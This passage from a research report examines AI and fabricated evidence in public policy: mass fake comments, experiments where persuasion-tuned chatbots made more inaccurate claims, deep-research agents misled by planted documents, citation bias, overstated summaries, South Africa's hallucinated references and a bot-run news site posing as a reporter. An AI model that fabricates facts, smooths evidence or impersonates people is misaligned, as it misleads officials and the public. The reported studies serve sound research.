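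Some of the fakes were also varied. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments for repeal that followed one template. Each sentence was assembled from interchangeable phrases, so few comments were identical. Kao could expose the template because the same synonyms kept appearing in the same positions, a pattern that text from a language model doesn't have.

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and said it had not relied on the non-substantive comments. If so, the fake comments had little effect on the decision. They still made the total useless as a measure of opinion, including the opinions in the roughly four million comments that the investigators did not class as fake.

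### Two early experiments with language models

Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether a language model could fabricate public comments and described the test in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019). Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid program, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes, and the government had invited comments. Weiss used GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, to write 1,001 comments, and a program submitted them over four days. He stopped when they made up more than half of all comments (55.3 percent of 1,810), then told the agency and withdrew them.

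Weiss also asked 108 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to sort comments into human and machine-written. After practicing on easier examples, they classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Agency staff, unlike these workers, know the subject and might notice a sudden burst of submissions, but the agency's website had accepted all 1,001 machine-written comments.

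*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) describes a 2020 experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent more than 32,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators on six issues, including guns, health care and education. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote the others. Kreps and Kriner randomized which kind each legislator received, so any difference in replies could be attributed to the emails.

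On three of the issues, legislators' reply rates to machine-written and human-written letters did not differ significantly. On the other three, they answered the machine-written letters less often, by about four percentage points on average. Across all six issues, the gap was about two points. A reply is limited evidence that a letter was convincing, since an aide can send a standard acknowledgment without believing the letter or even finishing it. The experiment shows that offices treated machine-written letters much like human-written ones, but not that the letters changed anybody's vote.

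### The air-quality vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to reduce smog-forming gases from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for zero-emission models, starting at 30 percent in 2027 and reaching 90 percent in 2036, and charged them a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected them 7 to 5.

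In February 2026 a Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that more than 20,000 of the opposing comments came through CiviClick. The company sells software for advocacy campaigns and has advertised itself as "AI-powered". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, the region's gas utility and a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

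CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. Klink said in the same magazine that CiviClick had guaranteed results and met its targets early, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

The volume made the district's staff suspicious, because most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. They contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Staff also noticed that many messages under different names had come from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

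Three of the five people who replied denied sending a letter, but five replies are too few to show how common this was. Even if the five had been chosen at random, the true share of people who had sent nothing could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. They also chose whether to answer, and a person alarmed to learn of a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than one who remembers sending it. Some people may also have clicked through an online form and forgotten. The shared address is weak evidence of fabrication, since advocacy software can send messages on behalf of its users. The district said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

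It is also unclear from the published evidence whether AI wrote any of the messages. Planning Magazine notes that the district did not definitively conclude that the comments were AI-generated. Clevinger did not respond to the first investigation but later told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick had not used its AI tools in this campaign. The company also denies sending messages without people's consent. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical that CiviClick had not used AI.

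Later accounts often leave out this uncertainty, and some exaggerate the denials. *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, a Sierra Club press release published by CleanTechnica, says "several" people denied sending comments, when three had. ("Astroturf" means fake grassroots support.) A group of local government associations then wrote to the state legislature that "many" people had denied it, and that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill on the subject, quotes that letter.

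### Forged emails in the Bay Area

The evidence that people did not consent is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to send emails to the board of the regional air district. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, told the newspaper, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

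Speak4 also advertises AI features, but Takemura cautions that these comments may not have been AI-generated either. Ten denials are enough to show a problem with consent, but not to determine how many of the other emails were genuine. According to Sierra Club (2026), the Bay Area Council, whose members include Chevron and an oil industry association, backs the Common Sense Coalition.

CiviClick has faced similar complaints in North Carolina, where it produced emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents, who said they had not sent anything.

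In the spring of 2026, twenty-two elected officials in California asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both California campaigns. Takemura had reported in March that no formal investigation had begun.

### Did the comments change the vote?

The Los Angeles Times, citing people inside the agency, reported that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the board. Klink went further and said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he was promoting his own work in a sponsored article, so his claim is weak evidence. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air*, written by an observer who supported the rules, provides a better clue. It reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes, and that one who voted no said some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

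But there were other reasons to vote no. On the day of the vote, CalMatters (2025) reported that concerns about affordability had mostly driven the decision. The vote also split by region, with all six members from Orange County and the inland counties voting no, along with the member for the western cities of Los Angeles County. The top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules, and Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor who voted no, mentioned the threat as a reason for caution.

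The board had also heard much opposition from people whose identities are undisputed. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* found that a coalition including Southern California Gas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Most board members are city or county officials themselves, so they would have taken those views seriously. More than 200 people, on both sides, signed up to speak at the hearing. The Associated Press's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Rules to Phase Out Gas Furnaces* reports that the district had already weakened its original proposal after objections from the gas company and other businesses.

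On its website, South Coast AQMD posted many letters individually and others in batches marked by position. The batches contain 856 letters against the rules and 24 in favor. Some of the 856 may have come through CiviClick or from a template. One template, *SCAQMD Sample Opposition Letter*, comes with instructions to add a name and a short description before emailing it to the district. The count is therefore not proof that opposition would have been lopsided without the campaign, although the list also includes many cities, chambers of commerce and manufacturers that wrote in their own names.

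Even the total number of comments is uncertain. CalMatters and the Associated Press reported more than 30,000, while the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025) reported more than 14,000, a figure lower than the count of CiviClick's messages alone. The reporters may have been counting different things. For example, a campaign that writes directly to board members could generate several emails per person.

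A single switched vote would have produced a 6–6 tie and the rules would still have failed, so the comments were decisive only if they moved at least two of the seven members who voted no. They possibly did, since a member who cited affordability might have cared less about it without thousands of apparent constituents complaining about costs. But the regional split, the lawsuit threat and the cities' opposition could explain the result without the emails. The comments probably added pressure, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they changed the outcome. To find out, researchers would need to know how each member leaned before the campaign and how many of the emails each one saw.

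The Bay Area is only a loose comparison. The environmental group Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026) reports that the board there went ahead with its own water-heater rules in May 2026. By then the forged emails were public knowledge, which may have made any mass opposition less convincing.

### People who need the help

Treating every machine-written comment as fake would silence some real people. Someone who speaks little English can explain a problem to a chatbot in Spanish and send the district a clear letter in English. The letter expresses that person's own view, even if a model chose every word. The Assembly committee's analysis makes the same point about people with disabilities, who may find these tools especially valuable. Companies have long paid lawyers and consultants to write their comments, so a cheap drafting tool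 can also narrow the gap between them and everyone else.

Objector, a British service, shows how the same product can create both the benefit and the problem. Hannah and Paul George designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. It scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact and drafts a letter. This gives residents help they might otherwise have to buy from a planning consultant. It also lets them object to far more applications than they previously had the energy to fight, and experts have warned that the objections could bring the planning system to a halt.

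For a single comment, it matters more whether the named person exists and agreed to send it than whether a machine helped with the wording. California adopted roughly this distinction in September 2026. *SB 1159* (2026), as posted on GovBuddy, forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part in a government proceeding. It explicitly lets people use AI for their own comments, as long as they do not send many more than an ordinary person would. But the ban covers only fakes made with AI. If a company put people's names on a form letter written without AI and did not get their permission, as contractors did in 2017, prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud or impersonation.

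Checking consent also has drawbacks. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings without giving their real names. To verify commenters' identities, officials would have to ask for information that some people have good reason to withhold. The Southern California district is considering human verification for all submissions. Plummer wants the fakes investigated but fears that such barriers will discourage real people from commenting.

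## Does inaccurate evidence persuade people and mislead AI systems?

Experiments can measure persuasion more directly than anyone could after the CiviClick campaign. Researchers ask people for an opinion, randomly assign them a persuasive or neutral message, and then ask again. Several large experiments have used language models to do the persuading, and in some of them researchers also checked whether the models' claims were true.

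### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Adults recruited online rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, chatted with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, then rated the statements again. The model had instructions to argue for one side of one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this figure counts responses, and one person could take part more than once. According to a researcher's notes on the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, 42,357 people took part.

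Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to move opinion more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim.

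The correlation between the number of factual claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99. The experimenters also randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so conversations with more claims may have been more persuasive for another reason, such as sounding more expert.

The researchers then checked 466,769 claims using a language model with web search. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The model rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but the share was lower when the most persuasive models were instructed to use facts.

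| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Training a system to persuade also made it less accurate, but by a smaller amount. The team built a scoring model that predicted how far a reply would shift somebody's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least twelve drafts. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Across the small and large open-weight models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations of that kind contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which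 29.7 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 percent across all conversations.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). If so, the falsehoods are a by-product of trying to persuade and don't make the chatbot more persuasive.

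One part of the British study told a large model to use fabricated information. The model became 0.73 points less persuasive, which could be chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so the test barely changed accuracy. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion. When they trained models to imitate earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points with no measurable change in persuasiveness. Persuasive systems therefore don't have to be less accurate, even if pushing them to make more claims tends to reduce their accuracy.

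In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points in text conversations, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved it less than the debaters did.

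The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, a model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion among 13 groups of conversations, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. This difference is weak evidence, since it is based on 13 averages and conversations with more claims usually contain a larger number of accurate ones too. Stronger evidence is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from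 inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A false statistic may therefore work about as well as a true one for an unscrupulous advocate, and it takes less effort to find.

Much of the effect wears off. In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations, and found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. A campaign run in the week before a vote would lose little of its effect before people voted.

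### Voters

Lin and colleagues tested the same kind of conversation on voters in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review since updated to cover this work, reports that the effects partly lasted more than a month.

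Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones, but PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the less accurate chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive. This is consistent with the British finding that false claims do not make arguments more persuasive. Rand also cautions that accurate claims can mislead by omission, which a fact-checker who scores one sentence at a time will miss.

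All these chatbots had instructions to persuade. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) tested people in Britain who used a chatbot to research political questions. Their belief in true information rose and their belief in misinformation fell by as much as among people who searched the web. A chatbot's accuracy in politics therefore seems to depend heavily on its instructions.

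### What the experiments leave out

Written text can persuade too, although these studies mostly tested conversation. The British experiments included 200-word messages written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Conversations were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. Findings differ on how much conversation adds. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither conversation nor tailoring was more persuasive than a single basic argument. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested messages of 150 to 250 words on 25,982 American adults and found that those from larger models were only slightly more persuasive than those from smaller ones.

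A 200-word message is very different from a forty-page brief with footnotes, which a busy official may skim or read only in summary. None of these experiments isolates the effect of an invented reference. To do that, researchers would have to show different readers the same claim with a real source, a fabricated one or none, and compare how many believed it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes debates in which a model used fabricated statistics and shifted more opinions than ordinary human arguments did. But those debates were also personalized, so the result could come from the personalization, the writing or the false numbers.

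Researchers paid members of the public to take part in these studies. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on persuasion by AI measures attitudes after forced exposure. Outside an experiment, people can close the window. They may also agree with an argument without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that studies have found the conversations with the most information, which change attitudes most, are less effective at getting people to act. They cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), in which chatbots asked people to sign real petitions.

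No published experiment appears to have tested whether false evidence from a language model persuades policymakers or legislative staff. In the closest one, Kreps and Kriner sent emails to state legislators, but they measured replies rather than persuasion. Officials might resist false evidence better than the public because they know the subject and have colleagues to ask, or worse because they handle many subjects in little time and expect a submission to contain plenty of facts. In the 2026 experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so knowledge may help a little.

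Officials also usually hear from more than one side. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, writes that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. In these experiments, each person heard from only one side. A rebuttal might cancel most of the effect, particularly if it exposed a false claim. But if both sides submitted hundreds of unchecked claims, officials might stop checking and rely on what they already believed. No experiment has tested which outcome is more likely.

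Making people suspicious reduces the persuasive effect of good arguments as well as bad ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), GPT-4.1 argued for views on which academic economists agree and was told not to fabricate evidence. Among 2,144 Americans, a warning that the chatbot was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning before a conversation offers some protection. A better warning would make people doubt false claims more than true ones, but this is hard to achieve when readers cannot tell the two apart.

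### When a machine reads the evidence

An official who receives hundreds of submissions has reason to ask a language model to summarize them. The model's judgment then matters too, because the official may see only what the summary includes.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether deep research agents adopt false conclusions from misleading documents. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They placed these among the search results of two open-source agents, each run with three language models. No report reached the false conclusion without a planted document. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 percent of reports endorsed it as their own finding. Adding more documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61.0 percent with three.

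The zero is unsurprising, because a system is unlikely to arrive at somebody else's made-up conclusion on its own. The 54.7 percent measures how easily one well-placed document can mislead an agent that has other sources available, not how often agents encounter such documents on the open web, since the researchers wrote each document to fit the question and put it where the agent would search.

The format of the three planted documents mattered more than the authority of their supposed source. When they looked like research papers, 61.0 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 53.0 percent for blogs, 44.0 percent for news articles and 37.5 percent for social media posts. When the papers were attributed to a low-authority institution, 46.2 percent of reports still adopted it. Timing made the largest difference, with a rate of 85.5 percent when the documents arrived just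 before the agent wrote its report, about twice the rate when they arrived at the start. An agent that still has research to do may find other sources that contradict the false documents or outnumber them.

The team also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, this time giving it the documents directly while still letting it search the web. This is closer to how staff would use it if they uploaded a folder of submissions. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one document and 54 percent when given three. When the documents were attributed to low-authority institutions, the rate was 8 percent, much lower than for the other agents.

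The agents could have caught these documents. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with search, including all three used in the open-source agents, had classed as misleading when asked to check them. The same models accepted the documents' conclusions during a longer task in which checking was only one step. Telling one agent at the outset to verify its evidence lowered the acceptance rate from 60–76 percent, depending on the model, to 37–57 percent. Having a second agent check the finished report also helped, but combining the two measures sometimes worked worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

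### What an invented citation does to a model's answer

The planted documents contained whole arguments. Two other studies tested what happens when a single claim comes with an invented citation.

Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, gave three older models false claims with and without made-up sources. GPT-4o-mini gave false answers to 24 percent of the claims without a source. The rate rose to 64 percent with a random source and 61 percent with one that suited the topic. These figures are rough because another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers. It could not look up sources and had scored only 75.2 percent on a standard test of spotting hallucinations.

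Mao and colleagues used only false claims, so they could not tell whether citations made models more likely to accept a claim or just less accurate. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) also tested true claims in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. They attached real or invented citations to statements about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and compared seven models' error rates on the same kinds of claim with and without citations. The table shows the effect of invented citations.

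| Model | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 points higher | Lower |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 19.6 points higher | Lower |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points higher | Lower |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 points higher | Higher |
| Phi-4 Mini | 3.8 points higher | Higher |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7 points higher | Higher |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 points higher | Little change |

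Khurana and colleagues conclude that models defer to citations as a sign of authority. That could explain why the Gemma models and Phi-4 accepted more false claims when these came with a source. It poorly explains the results for Llama, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the first three models in the table. With citations, they rejected more false claims but also more true ones, which looks like general suspicion. A model may detect a problem with a citation and then reject the accurate statement attached to it. The journal's prestige made no consistent difference for any model, which is also hard to reconcile with deference.

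Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication cannot be the only cause. However, some of the real citations were poor matches, because the researchers had no sources for the general-knowledge claims and borrowed citations from other fields. As in the earlier study, the judge was a language model that could not check whether a source existed. The seven models did not include the most capable current ones.

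This kind of suspicion could hurt someone who drafts a brief carelessly. If the council in the speed-limit example screened submissions with one of the more suspicious models, the model could dismiss a correct statement about pedestrian deaths because of the invented citation "Oduya and Pratley, 2021".

### How summaries lose their qualifications

AI systems can also distort genuine evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that are firmer or broader than the cited documents justify. Suppose several studies find that lower speed limits reduced deaths where police enforced them, and another finds no effect without enforcement. A smoothed report would state that lower limits reduce deaths and cite all the studies.

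The researchers had seven systems write reports and extracted the main conclusions. One language model searched the cited documents for support, another searched them for exceptions, and a third scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the smoothing was serious enough to mislead. Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 23 to 32 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

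These rates depend on judgments that people also disagree about. Two human raters gave the same score to 58 percent of a sample of 73 conclusions and were within one point of each other on 96 percent. One of them confirmed 62 percent of the conclusions that the model had scored 3 or higher. The large gap between Gemini and the OpenAI systems is more reliable than any single percentage.

Singha Roy and colleagues cite earlier work on shorter texts that found the same tendency. In a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, language models were nearly five times more likely than human writers to overgeneralize. Asking which of two approaches is more promising can also lead the system to pick one and leave out the evidence for the other, and officials often need to ask that kind of question.

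One reason for smoothing is that the systems seldom read what they cite. In one set of reports, Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on short search extracts, which often leave out a study's limitations. The researchers gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instruction had a much smaller effect.

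## What has already happened in debates over AI policy?

In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI after reporters found that its reference list included articles that do not exist. It is the clearest known case of fabricated evidence delaying a government's AI policy. Invented sources have also appeared in the legal defense of a law on deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio of real people), and critics of the AI industry have received interview requests in the name of an invented reporter.

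### South Africa's draft policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the 86-page draft on April 10 and gave the public until June 10 to comment. *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the draft's proposals, which included a national AI commission, a regulator, an ethics board and an ombudsperson. An "insurance superfund" would have compensated people harmed by AI when it was unclear who was liable. Organizations using AI would probably have had to let auditors examine their systems, explain automated decisions and allow a person to override them. Some people in the technology industry already disliked the plan. The investor Stafford Masie warned that it could regulate South Africa out of the global AI economy, according to TechCentral.

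Reporters at the news site News24 checked all 67 references in the draft policy. They concluded in *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) that at least six were made up, though they could not establish the exact number. One cited the *AI Policy Journal*, which does not seem to exist. Others attributed invented articles to real journals. The reporters wrote to the editors of those journals, and three confirmed that they could not find the articles. The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* added that nobody named Burman, one of the supposed authors, had ever published there. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three references and could not find those works either.

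The department told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" and that these did not affect the substance or direction of the policy. But on April 26, the day after the story appeared, the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft. In the statement reprinted in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

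Six of the policy's 67 references, or 9 percent, were fictitious. DLA Piper put the share of fictitious academic references at 10 percent or more and wrote that this suggested AI had generated the policy itself, but invented references do not show who or what wrote the text around them. ITWeb reports that the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary hearing in May that officials had indicated they used ChatGPT to edit the document. She said the department had traced the false references to their origin but would not give details until its investigation ended.

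Editing alone could have introduced the references, as happened when Maxim Topaz had a chatbot polish his article. AI use is established in this case and very probably explains the references, but the department has not publicly shown how they got in.

It is also unclear how much the policy depended on the invented articles. News24's report does not link them to particular proposals. Fasken, another law firm, expected the redraft to keep roughly the same direction, because the government's 2024 framework for AI policy remains in place. If Fasken is right, the department's first response was partly correct, but the invented references did little except make the draft look better researched than it was.

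Malatsi told the hearing that his ministry had not verified each reference and that the department had no system for catching undisclosed AI use. According to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026), he said in September that his office had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onward. Both statements can be true, because a reviewer can debate every proposal in a document without checking its references.

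The department suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated. Members of Parliament worried that the two might become scapegoats for a wider lack of oversight. Malatsi appointed an unpaid panel of specialists, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to guide the redraft. He said the panel would check that all the references were genuine, according to The Citizen.

Cabinet approved the formal withdrawal in June, after it had already been announced. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the official notice was dated June 12, two days after the consultation was due to close.

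The replacement draft has also been delayed. In May, the department planned to invite comments on it in January 2027. By late October, an official said that the public would not see it before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Nearly a year will therefore pass between the two drafts, although the government may also use the time to reconsider the policy.

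Some of the reported damage is more doubtful. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, calls the country's absence from the map a direct consequence of the policy's collapse. But the draft was already late when it came out, because the original timetable had called for adoption in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended. South Africa might well have had no final policy by August even if every reference had been real.

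### An expert witness in Minnesota

Minnesota bans spreading deepfakes in some circumstances if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson sued the state, arguing that the law violates freedom of speech, and asked a federal judge to suspend it while the case continued. Attorney General Keith Ellison defended the law with declarations from two professors, including Jeff Hancock, who directs Stanford University's Social Media Lab.

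The challengers alleged that Hancock's declaration included fabricated material. When Ellison's office asked him about the allegation, Hancock admitted that two of the articles he had cited did not exist and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. In a January 2025 order in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota traced the errors to his use of GPT-4o in drafting. Hancock usually checked the references in his academic articles with software, but he had not done so for this declaration, which he signed under penalty of perjury.

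Provinzino accepted that Hancock had not cited the fake sources intentionally, and she did not fault him for using AI. Hancock stood by his claims, including those supported by the fake citations. But Provinzino excluded his testimony, writing that even if the claims were accurate, citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also declined to consider the corrected version that the state had asked to file. Deloitte and the White House commission on childhood disease, by contrast, were able to replace their invented sources and republish.

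The challengers, who had exposed the invented articles, also wanted the judge to exclude the second declaration, by Jevin West of the University of Washington. They quoted a passage in his 2020 book saying that regulating misinformation conflicts with the constitutional protection of speech. In the order, Provinzino found the quotation selective, because later in the same paragraph West and his co-author wrote that a democracy's need for an informed public could justify government regulation of social media. The judge had to read the rest of the paragraph to see this, since a check that the book exists and contains the quoted words would have found nothing wrong.

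The state lost Hancock as a witness, but the judge kept West's declaration, which gave her much of the same background on deepfakes. She also refused to suspend the law, for reasons unrelated to Hancock's citations.

### A news site with an invented reporter

Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy. In April 2026 he received an interview request about an AI bill in Tennessee from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email already gave the article's full title, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, had received a similar request in February. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety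 advocates*, the February request was for an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months and described its work as independent reporting, but named no editors or writers. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston examined the code the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code included a form with a space for background information "for the AI to use" in writing a story, another for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask, and a button to generate a draft.

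The site also left its internal records open to anyone who knew the address. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the site published them all. Typically, all the reviewer's objections to an article were marked as resolved within 44 seconds, and the article was published 10 seconds later. Johnston also ran the articles through an AI-text detector, which classed 69 percent as fully machine-written and 28 percent as partly machine-written. Such detectors can be wrong, and the site's code is better evidence.

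Some of the people quoted were real, including Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, who wrote on LinkedIn that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with a group he described as independent journalists. Many other quotations appeared to come from material already on the web. Johnston mainly investigated who produced the articles, not whether their claims were true, so the clearest falsehoods are the fake reporter and the site's description of itself. In another case, a news site quoted invented "experts" from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

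About 15 percent of Acutus's articles covered AI. They criticized states that regulate it, cast doubt on the AI company Anthropic and blamed critics' rhetoric for violence against OpenAI. One targeted John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. The article named the clients of his unrelated consulting business and reported that Acutus had asked each one whether it would keep working with him. Such inquiries can hurt a critic's income even if nobody reads the article.

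Johnston's headline also said that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. This one, Leading the Future, has $125 million and opposes state regulation of AI. Its main funders are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The evidence that the super PAC was funding the site is much weaker than the evidence about how the site worked.

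| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software drafted and reviewed most of the articles | The site's code and internal records | Observed |
| "Michael Chen" is a bot | The code mentions an AI interviewer, and searches found no such reporter | Strong inference |
| The public relations firm Novus Public Affairs runs the site | Its president wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site, and several articles favored Novus clients | Plausible inference |
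| Leading the Future pays for the site | Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Weak inference |

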